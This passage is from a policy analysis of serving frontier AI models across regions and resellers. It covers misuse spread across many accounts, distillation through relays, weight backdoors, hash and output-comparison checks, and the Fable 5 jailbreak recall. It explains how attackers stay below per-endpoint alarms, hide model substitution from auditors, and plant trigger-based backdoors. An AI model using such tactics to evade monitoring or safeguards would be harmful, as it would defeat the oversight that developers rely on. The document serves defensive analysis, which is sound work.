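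A developer could give each endpoint a different filter so that one jailbreak wouldn't work on all of them. Different filters help when a request has to pass more than one, as with Google's extra check on images. They backfire when an attacker can choose the endpoint, since the attacker will pick the one with the weakest filter. With identical safeguards, the same fix also works everywhere once every site has installed it.

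Models have often refused dangerous requests less reliably in languages with little training data, and a safeguard classifier trained on few Swahili examples will probably miss more of these requests in Swahili. But anyone can send Swahili prompts to a server in Ohio, so closing a site in Nairobi wouldn't remove the weakness. The weakness is specific to an endpoint only if the seller there uses its own filter, or if the people who review that endpoint's alerts can't read the language. A local partner might have a better filter for the language and more reviewers who can read it.

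### Staying below every alarm

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A single request for a phishing email looks like an innocent one, so a seller has to notice that someone is sending far too many. An attacker can avoid being noticed by dividing the requests among accounts, regions and sellers.

A hypothetical developer offers its model through three sellers, each with one endpoint in each of four regions. Each seller investigates any account that sends more than 1,000 requests flagged as suspicious in a day. Each of the 12 endpoints also has an alarm for its daily total of flagged requests. An endpoint wrongly flags about 8,000 requests from innocent customers a day, with a standard deviation of 3,000, so the alarm threshold is 20,000, four standard deviations above that average.

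An attacker wants to send 120,000 suspicious requests a day. With 240 accounts sending 500 each, no account reaches its limit. With 20 of those accounts at each endpoint, every endpoint sees 18,000 suspicious requests, which is high but below the alarm. The result changes if someone adds up the counts and sets the alarm for the total by the same rule:

| How the developer and sellers count | Normal daily count | Alarm | Count during the attack | Largest attack that triggers no alarm |
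|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each endpoint separately | 8,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 144,000 |
| Each seller across its four regions | 32,000 | 56,000 | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| All 12 endpoints together | 96,000 | 137,600 | 216,000 | 41,600 |

The pooled alarm is more sensitive because random ups and downs at different endpoints partly cancel out. In this example, each seller could catch the attack by adding up its own four regions, without telling a competitor anything. A more careful attacker who sent 60,000 a day would escape the sellers' separate alarms and trigger only the alarm on the full total.

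Pooling helps less if legitimate traffic rises and falls everywhere at once, as it might when a new model comes out. If traffic at all 12 endpoints moved exactly together, the alarm threshold for the total would have to be so high that pooling gained nothing.

If the developer served everyone through one endpoint, it would have the combined count automatically. Separate endpoints therefore create a risk, but the developer can remove much of it by sharing counts between sites, without closing any of them.

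### Distillation through resellers

The best-documented case of misuse split across endpoints is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and takes many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers went through resellers, who spread the requests across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers.

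OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, as Just Security reported.

In September, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory described pooled accounts, resellers and ways around regional bans. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction.

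Anthropic published larger figures two days later. Dividing its counts by the number of accounts and days shows how ordinary each account could look:

| Campaign alleged by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | Under 26 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day between May and July | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Under 860 |
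| Moonshot, over ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The first row comes from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the second from ThePrint and the third from 안, who discloses a business tie to MiniMax. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. Some accounts were probably much busier than average, but six requests a day is unlikely to trigger an alarm that checks each account separately.

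Moonshot's requests were also harder to recognize. In February, Anthropic had described distillation prompts as highly repetitive. But Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek later sent their own customers' live questions to Claude and used the answers as training data. These questions are varied, so they blend in with normal traffic.

A developer can obtain a model's outputs without sending it requests. 안 reports Anthropic's claim that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations with Claude from a data vendor, which had saved them as they passed through a resale service. An identity check on SenseTime would not have prevented this purchase.

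Resellers charge as little as a tenth of the official price, and some suppliers reportedly replace a blocked account within 24 hours. Some resellers also misrepresent which model they sell. When researchers audited 17 such services, one that claimed to sell Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 on a medical test on which the real model scores nearly 84. Anyone who trained on those answers would have been copying a much weaker model.

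China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory, saying the accusation had no basis in fact or law and calling distillation a common technique that American companies also use, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

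China's internet regulator nevertheless questioned all seven companies in Anthropic's September report, then narrowed its inquiry to DeepSeek and Moonshot. 안, who cites The Information for this, thinks the regulator was concerned because the two companies had sent Chinese users' data, including police records and camera footage, to the United States by passing on live questions.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, so it is less valuable to an attacker than stealing the weights. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese compliance professional as saying that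 neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

### Did regional sites make it easier?

The available evidence suggests that foreign sites made little difference. The security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 relay servers that help people in China use American models (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). A relay pools accounts and forwards customers' requests, so the developer sees only the relay's address. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to 304 relays in one cluster in the United States. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic. The researchers couldn't read the requests, so they couldn't confirm that any of them were for distillation, but the connections show that people can get around a regional ban through relays in the developer's home country.

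Blocking relays by hosting company wouldn't be very effective either, because the first 10,867 that Team Cymru confirmed were on 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them.

Moonshot's 5,380 accounts were in Singapore and Japan, but their location doesn't show that regional sites processed their requests. Anthropic could have sold access in those countries and still run every request in Virginia. The February disclosure doesn't identify the sites that processed requests from the other campaigns.

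Regional sites could help a distiller in two smaller ways. AWS sets quotas by region, so a customer with the full quota in each of ten regions may be able to send ten times as much traffic as in one. Anthropic's own service prevents this across its US and global settings, which share a quota. A nearby site would also shorten the wait for real customers like Moonshot's, though probably by only a fraction of a second.

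Additional sellers seem to matter more. Anthropic found that Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognize as one operation because it used a variety of account types. Each cloud company offers another place to sign up and sees only part of the traffic.

### Pooled logs and privacy

Adding up counts raises few privacy problems. In the invented example, the sellers had to share 12 numbers a day, and no customer's text had to leave its region.

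To connect the accounts behind those numbers, investigators look for shared payment details, matching addresses and coordinated timing, some of which is personal data under European law. Reading the conversations is even more intrusive. Ansari compares monitoring at this level to the surveillance of communications, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws would allow as much detail as effective enforcement needs. Handapangoda (2026) warns in *Cross-Border Data Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* that European and Chinese data laws conflict, and that poor audit trails across borders make it hard to establish who was responsible for a leak. Handapangoda's proposed system prevented nearly all illegal transfers in a simulation, which is weak evidence that it would work for a real service.

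A developer could leave most of the data at each site, which would run classifiers locally and send the developer only a risk score and a coded account identifier. If all sellers coded identifiers the same way, the same payment card would produce the same identifier everywhere, and investigators could wait to request the text until a group of accounts looked suspicious. Regulators might still treat the identifiers as personal data. For customers whose contracts forbid keeping any text, a site could score each request as it arrived, but nobody could read the request later.

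The September advisory calls for developers, cloud companies and resellers to share intelligence, but SecureWorld notes that it doesn't specify who should organize this or what legal protection companies would have. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. In some of the February cases, its partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify who was responsible.

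Shared reports also spread mistakes. A university group that runs a large benchmark may send thousands of similar prompts from new accounts, much as a distiller would. If one seller mistook the group for a distiller and put it on a shared list, the group could lose access to every supplier instead of just one. The advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, so an honest customer might not learn there was anything to appeal. It would be safer to use a shared report as a reason to investigate an account than as proof of guilt.

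I would put counts first, then coded identifiers, and text only for specific suspects.

### When a state runs the servers

Logs, filters and identity checks all depend on an operator that reports honestly. Ansari graded 20 ways of governing inference against different adversaries, and found 17 inadequate against a highly capable state that runs the servers, because such a state can run the model on its own machines, outside the platform that keeps the logs and applies the limits. The other three offered only partial protection: attestation from protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on how fast a customer can send requests.

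Even those partial grades may be too high. Ansari argues that a state would still need a commercial platform, with its limits, to operate at a large scale, but a state that had the weights and enough chips could run the model itself. A signature can show that an answer came from the developer's system, but it can't stop someone from running a stolen copy without signatures. The grades are also largely one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed on five, but rated only how ready they were for use, not how well they would resist an adversary.

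A state that controls only the company hosting a developer's site has less power to misuse the model than a state with a readable copy of the weights. If confidential computing works at the site, the developer can refuse to release the key that decrypts the weights to a machine whose filters someone has removed. The developer can also cut off an account or the whole site. It loses these powers once the state has a readable copy, so the worst misuse that a foreign site could make possible would begin with the theft of the weights.

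## Keeping every copy unaltered, patched and open to recall

Each new serving site gives the developer another copy of the model to check, update and, if something goes wrong, switch off. A lapse at one site can undo the work done at the others, because attackers can still use a jailbreak that has been blocked at every endpoint but one.

### What someone can change

The most direct way to tamper with a model is to change its weights. A little extra training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. An attacker can also interfere while the model is running, without changing the weights file. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to check a model's calculations, considers attackers on a compromised server who alter the prompts or the model's intermediate results.

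A company hosting the model might lower its numerical precision, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, to run it on fewer chips. The company may mean no harm, but customers would get answers from a version the developer never tested for safety.

Someone can also remove the safeguards without changing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which AWS describes as the same model as Fable without the safety classifiers. Anthropic sold Fable to the public but limited Mythos to a small group of organizations because of its hacking abilities. Anyone who could switch off the classifiers around a copy of Fable would have something close to Mythos.

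### What a file hash proves

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single bit produces a different hash, so a site can show that its weights match the original without sending terabytes of data. But the developer needs a trustworthy hash to compare against. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a hash from the same untrusted source as the file shows only that the two match, not that the model behaves well.

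A developer can solve part of this problem by signing the hashes. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in models with an added memory component, describes how:

1. The developer lists the hash of every file in an approved version of the model and signs the list.
2. Before loading the model, the site checks the signature and recomputes each hash.
3. The site refuses to load the model if any file is missing, added or altered.

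When the researchers installed their backdoor in a full model, the check flagged exactly the six components they had changed. The backdoor did not change the memory table, so checking only that table would have missed it.

Signed hashes don't help if someone tampers with the model before the developer signs it, or takes over the signing system. In either case, every site would accept the altered files. Checking the hash also misses changes made after the file is loaded. For example, software could load the approved file and then round the weights to a lower precision, and the file's hash would still match.

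A hijacked machine could also report the correct hash without computing it. Attestation makes this harder, if the hardware is sound. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs and need their own checks.

### Comparing the answers

A developer can also send the same prompts to a site and to a trusted copy, then compare the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) frames this as a test of whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Requiring identical answers wouldn't work, because unaltered copies often give different ones. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how often a small Llama model picked a different token just because the server was handling a different number of requests at once, and found rates of 0.36% to 0.59% of tokens, depending on the type of problem. If those rates stayed constant, 84% to 95% of 500-token answers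 from an unaltered copy would differ from the reference in at least one place.

The test becomes cheaper if the service returns the probability the model assigned to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token at a time and averages the logarithms of these probabilities over repeated requests. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Averaging makes this possible by reducing random variation. If the figure for one token varies randomly by about 0.02 between requests, the average of 100 requests varies by only about 0.002, so a lasting shift of 0.01 stands out.

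Any such test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a developer that checked thirty sites every hour would get about seven false alarms a day. If it investigated only when a site failed two checks in a row, it would get about one every two weeks. But if a single check catches 90% of real changes, requiring two failures in a row catches only 81%. Both calculations assume that errors happen by chance, but a site with unusual chips might fail every time.

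How often the tests miss an altered copy depends on the size of the change, the number of answers tested and the share of those answers that come from the altered copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) varied the share that came from a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2-9b model. Detection is much harder when the share is small. If only a tenth of the answers come from the altered copy, the difference in averages is a tenth as large as it would be if they all did, and a test needs about 100 times as many answers to find it.

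*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could make substitution harder to detect by mixing answers from the real model with answers from a substitute, or by recognizing test prompts and treating them differently. Global routing has a similar effect, because an altered site's answers are mixed with those from many unaltered sites. A developer should therefore test each site directly, preferably through ordinary customer accounts and with prompts that look like real traffic.

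Even a reliable alarm doesn't identify the cause, and a routine update could set it off too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, lower precision, distillation and a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) among the changes a deployed model can undergo.

To check that each site is still running its classifier, the developer has to send some prompts that the classifier should block, because answers to harmless prompts would get through with or without it. A backdoor is harder to find because the developer doesn't know the trigger, though planting it may shift the probabilities of ordinary answers enough to detect.

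### The faults of September 2025

Copies can behave differently without any attacker. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some users had been getting worse answers from Claude since August. Anthropic was serving its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needed its own software adjustments. Three faults overlapped:

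- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then made the problem worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on TPU servers sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.
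- Also on August 25, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a fault in the software that prepares programs for TPUs. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave badly wrong results and could leave out the most probable token altogether.

The faults affected sellers differently. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. The two TPU faults occurred only on Anthropic's own service. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much more trouble than others.

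Anthropic didn't start investigating until late August. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the different symptoms on each platform didn't point to a single cause.

Anthropic's account doesn't mention any change to the weights, so a hash check would presumably have passed throughout. The faults came from using several kinds of hardware and several groups of servers, not from serving the model in several countries. A developer could have had all three faults with the same mixture of chips in one country, and might have avoided the TPU faults by using identical machines, even across ten countries. Still, if accidents that large could go unexplained for weeks, a careful attacker could probably have hidden a smaller change. Anthropic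 planned to start running quality tests continuously on its live systems, which should make that harder.

### Getting a fix to every endpoint

Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing error on September 4. By September 16 the fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud, but it was still being rolled out on Bedrock when Anthropic published its account. The fault was rare on Bedrock, so the fix may have been less urgent there. When a fix is for a jailbreak, attackers can move to whichever endpoint gets it last.

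Suppose each site has a 95% chance of installing an urgent fix within a day, independently of the others. The chance that every site installs it in time is 54% with 12 sites and 21% with 30. If three companies run the sites, and each independently has a 95% chance of updating all of its own sites within a day, the chance is 86% however many sites there are. As with theft, the number of separate operators may matter more than the number of sites.

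Updating every site at once is risky because a bad update then harms everyone. Developers, including Anthropic, usually try a change on a small group of servers first. When the change is an urgent fix for a jailbreak, they have to weigh the damage a faulty filter might do against the extra hours that testing gives attackers to use the jailbreak.

A developer could instead run its classifiers at one central location, where a single update would protect every site. But each request would then have to travel to that location, which adds delay and may break a promise to keep the customer's text in one region. The developer could also stop sending requests to any site that misses a deadline for installing the fix. No unpatched site would then handle requests after the deadline, but the developer would lose some capacity and would need to know which version each site is running.

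A fix also can't undo what attackers did before it arrived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. If every seller keeps such records, the developer can search them for earlier uses of a newly discovered technique.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9, 2026. When Fable's classifiers detected a risky request about hacking or biology, the service sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend important software. Before the release, Anthropic, outside companies, and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards without finding a universal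 jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Amazon researchers then found a narrower one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic about it, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

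Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, 董 adds that the requirement applied until further notice and that violating it could lead to criminal and civil penalties.

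Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't require it to cut off. The models were offline by 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Techzine reported that some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, an earlier version.

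Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it does so in over 99% of cases. The few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough to help an attacker. If they did help, the 99% figure would be less reassuring. With an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer closed the account first.

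The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't weigh it against the 99%. After the relaunch, some users complained about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, so a false alarm usually means a weaker answer rather than none.

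Access came back in stages:

| When | Who regained access |
|---|---|
| From June 26 | A group of approved US organizations, to Mythos 5 |
| July 1 | Users worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, to Fable 5 |
| July 1 and soon after | Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, to Fable 5 |
| Still under discussion in early July | Other Glasswing members, including foreign ones, to Mythos 5 |

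The first approval covered more than 100 US institutions, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the approval also let those institutions' foreign employees use Mythos. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

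Access returned unevenly even within one cloud. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that on July 1, the model answered through Bedrock's US profile, but requests through the global profile failed. A third route returned an error saying that the model didn't exist. Classmethod couldn't establish the cause.

*Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026), a notice from a company that resells access, confirmed that the model was the same and only the classifiers had changed. Because both models had been offline, Anthropic could install the new classifier before reopening each route. During the September faults, by contrast, the service kept running while the fix spread. Closing every route first avoids a period when some are fixed and others aren't, but it leaves customers without the model, in this case for almost three weeks.

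### Did the jailbreak justify the order?

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the restrictions, so the government's case has come mostly from officials speaking to the press. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

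Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found a few minor flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

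These accounts can't both be right about how much the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic's tests are the more detailed public evidence, though the company had an obvious interest in the result, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing center agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked this one technique, which fits a narrow jailbreak better than one that unlocked everything. Unpublished evidence could still show that the jailbreak was broader.

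The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a demand to take Fable down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. An official told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

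Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were likely, and it argues that no developer can currently prevent them all. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. Reddie agrees that no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks for now. The Decoder reported that more than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls. The government could argue that a model with greater hacking abilities calls for a lower tolerance of jailbreaks, but that supports the order only if the jailbreak gave access to those abilities.

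The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organizations to an approved list for Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Council on Foreign Relations also mentions a theory that the order grew out of Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

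Herrera and Nolan also quote Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, who thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the laws behind it weren't designed for models that people use over the internet. The government lifted the order before a court could rule on that argument.

### A score for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale based on four questions:

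- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The scores combine into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Developers can raise the level if it seems too low, for example because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is assigned level 0 regardless of its other scores.

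This rule makes capability gain the most important factor. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious. A jailbreak that led to the same discovery today would score zero, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The score wouldn't have settled the argument in June. Anthropic said Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, which would put it at level 0 however easy it was to use. The officials said it gave access to the abilities of Mythos, so it would have scored much higher. To agree on a score, the two sides needed to test together whether other available models could do the same things. It would help if someone other than the developer did that testing, since the developer doesn't have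 to act if the score is low.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposed scoring system for jailbreaks with those that security teams already use for software flaws. A developer with many endpoints could use a jailbreak's score to set the deadline for fixing it. The developer might require a level 4 fix at every site within a few hours and automatically shut down any site that missed the deadline, while a level 1 fix could wait for the next routine update. Anthropic has so far promised to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks.

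### What a recall can't reach

Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because customers reached them through services that it or its partners controlled. A recall can still leave some routes to a model open. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for alternative model names, automatic fallbacks and outside vendors that might still send requests to a suspended model. The developer can block these requests at its own endpoints, but it first needs a complete list of where the model is running.

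Switching off an endpoint doesn't delete the weights behind it. Copies may remain on the site's drives and in backups, where someone can still steal them. For a short suspension, the developer would probably keep the files encrypted and withhold the key. For a permanent recall, the developer should have every copy deleted, but it can't easily prove that a host company kept none.

The developer can't patch or recall a stolen copy. The thief doesn't need the developer's endpoint or decryption key, and won't install a new classifier. Fable, the public version, uses the same model as Mythos, the restricted version. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable would get that model without the classifiers that made Fable safer to sell, so a site that serves only Fable needs protection as strong as one that serves Mythos.

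Published weights have the same problem on a larger scale. Lawfare reported that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Even if Z.ai removed its own download page, it couldn't delete the copies on other people's machines.

After a theft, a recall could help the thief. Mythos users were mostly defenders looking for flaws in their own software, and they lost access to the model for at least two weeks in June. If someone had already stolen a copy, the thief could have kept using it while the defenders had no access. A developer that suspects a theft may do better to close public access but keep its trusted users connected.

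## Rules on where weights may be kept

A stolen copy can't be recalled, so a government may want to limit where developers keep copies. The most explicit attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created an export control for model weights. Commerce never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

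### Controlling weights but not access

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that sending advanced models to any other country raises the risk of theft, even if the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. But it also said that American developers "may also need to store their models at facilities abroad" to serve foreign customers well, and it considered a strong position in the world market a matter of national security.

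The rule required a license to send the most advanced weights to any other country, but waived this requirement for companies and sites that met certain conditions. It placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.

This followed an older distinction in US export law between using software and downloading it. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), officials had long held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, provided they can't download it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic departed from that position by restricting foreigners' access to two models.

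Commerce did not estimate how much a foreign site adds to the risk of theft. Its main evidence was that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips. It argued that weights were riskier than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once. That is a good reason to worry about the consequences of a theft, but it is weak evidence that a theft is more likely at a foreign site than at one in the United States.

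### Which models the rule covered

The control covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic), under a new export category called 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures.

For a simple model that uses all its weights for every token, the rule's method of counting comes to:

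operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion weights would exceed the threshold if trained on 20 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10²⁶ operations) but not if trained on 10 trillion (6 × 10²⁵).

Operations spent on later fine-tuning also counted toward a model's total. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if that model's weights were secret, the operations spent training it. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations training a small model on such data from a secret model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's total is at least 2.2 × 10²⁶, so 4E091 covers it. A developer that kept its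 best model at home and served a smaller version of it abroad would often still have needed permission.

The rule exempted published weights, as well as adaptations of them that stayed within a limit on further training. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. Commerce reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that would become the effective threshold for closed models.

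### A site in Germany and a site in the Gulf

The rule sorted the world into three groups. The most trusted, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls "Tier 1", contained the United States and 18 others, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The least trusted group contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The middle group contained everyone else, including the Gulf states, India and Poland.

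The table shows what the weights control, once fully in force, would have required of a US developer that wanted to put a model covered by 4E091 at a new site in Frankfurt and another in Abu Dhabi.

| Who runs the site | Frankfurt | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| A company with its headquarters and any parent company in the top group | No license if the site meets the security conditions | No license if the site meets the security conditions |
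| A company with an Emirati parent | License needed, with a presumption of denial | License needed, with a presumption of denial |

The two columns are identical. Outside the embargoed countries and Macau, the outcome depended on where the operator had its headquarters, not on the site's location. The developer could have kept the weights in Abu Dhabi at its own site or an American cloud company's, but it could hardly have kept them at an Emirati company's site in Frankfurt.

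Ownership matters for security, but an American operator in Abu Dhabi is still subject to the Emirati government's power over the site. The weights control did not account for any difference between that power and the German government's power over a site in Germany.

The two countries differed in the rules on chips. An American company could generally send advanced chips to its Frankfurt site without a license. For a large site in Abu Dhabi, it would probably have applied to become a "universal validated end user", a company that Commerce has approved to build data centers in many countries. It could then have put at most 7% of its AI computing power in the Emirates, 25% in all countries outside the top group combined, and 50% outside the United States. These limits would have capped computing power but not the number of copies of the weights, since a small site holds the same weights as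 a large one.

The control also reached models made outside the United States. If a French developer had trained a model above the threshold on chips covered by US export rules, the model's weights would have fallen under 4E091. The developer could have stored them at its own site in Warsaw if the site met the conditions. It would have needed a US license to give a copy to a Polish cloud company, and Commerce would presumptively have refused the license.

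### What the site had to do

The security conditions were in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. The exception for weights depended on these conditions in both Germany and the Gulf. Sites had until January 15, 2026, to comply.

| Paragraph | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The building and its systems | The security controls the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data; a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor; defenses against tampering; no windows around the servers; a constant patrol, or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response |
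| 15 | The weights and software | Dedicated devices that no other organization uses; usage logs; limits on how fast data can leave through every interface that leads to the weights |
| 18 | The staff | Vetting for everyone with access; no unescorted access for people on US sanctions lists or people who have worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services; a program to detect insider threats |

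Many of these conditions would lower the risk of theft at an individual site, and RAND also recommends dedicated devices from SL3 upward. Paragraph 14 required procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", though it's hard to see how any procedure could stop the host state's police from seizing them.

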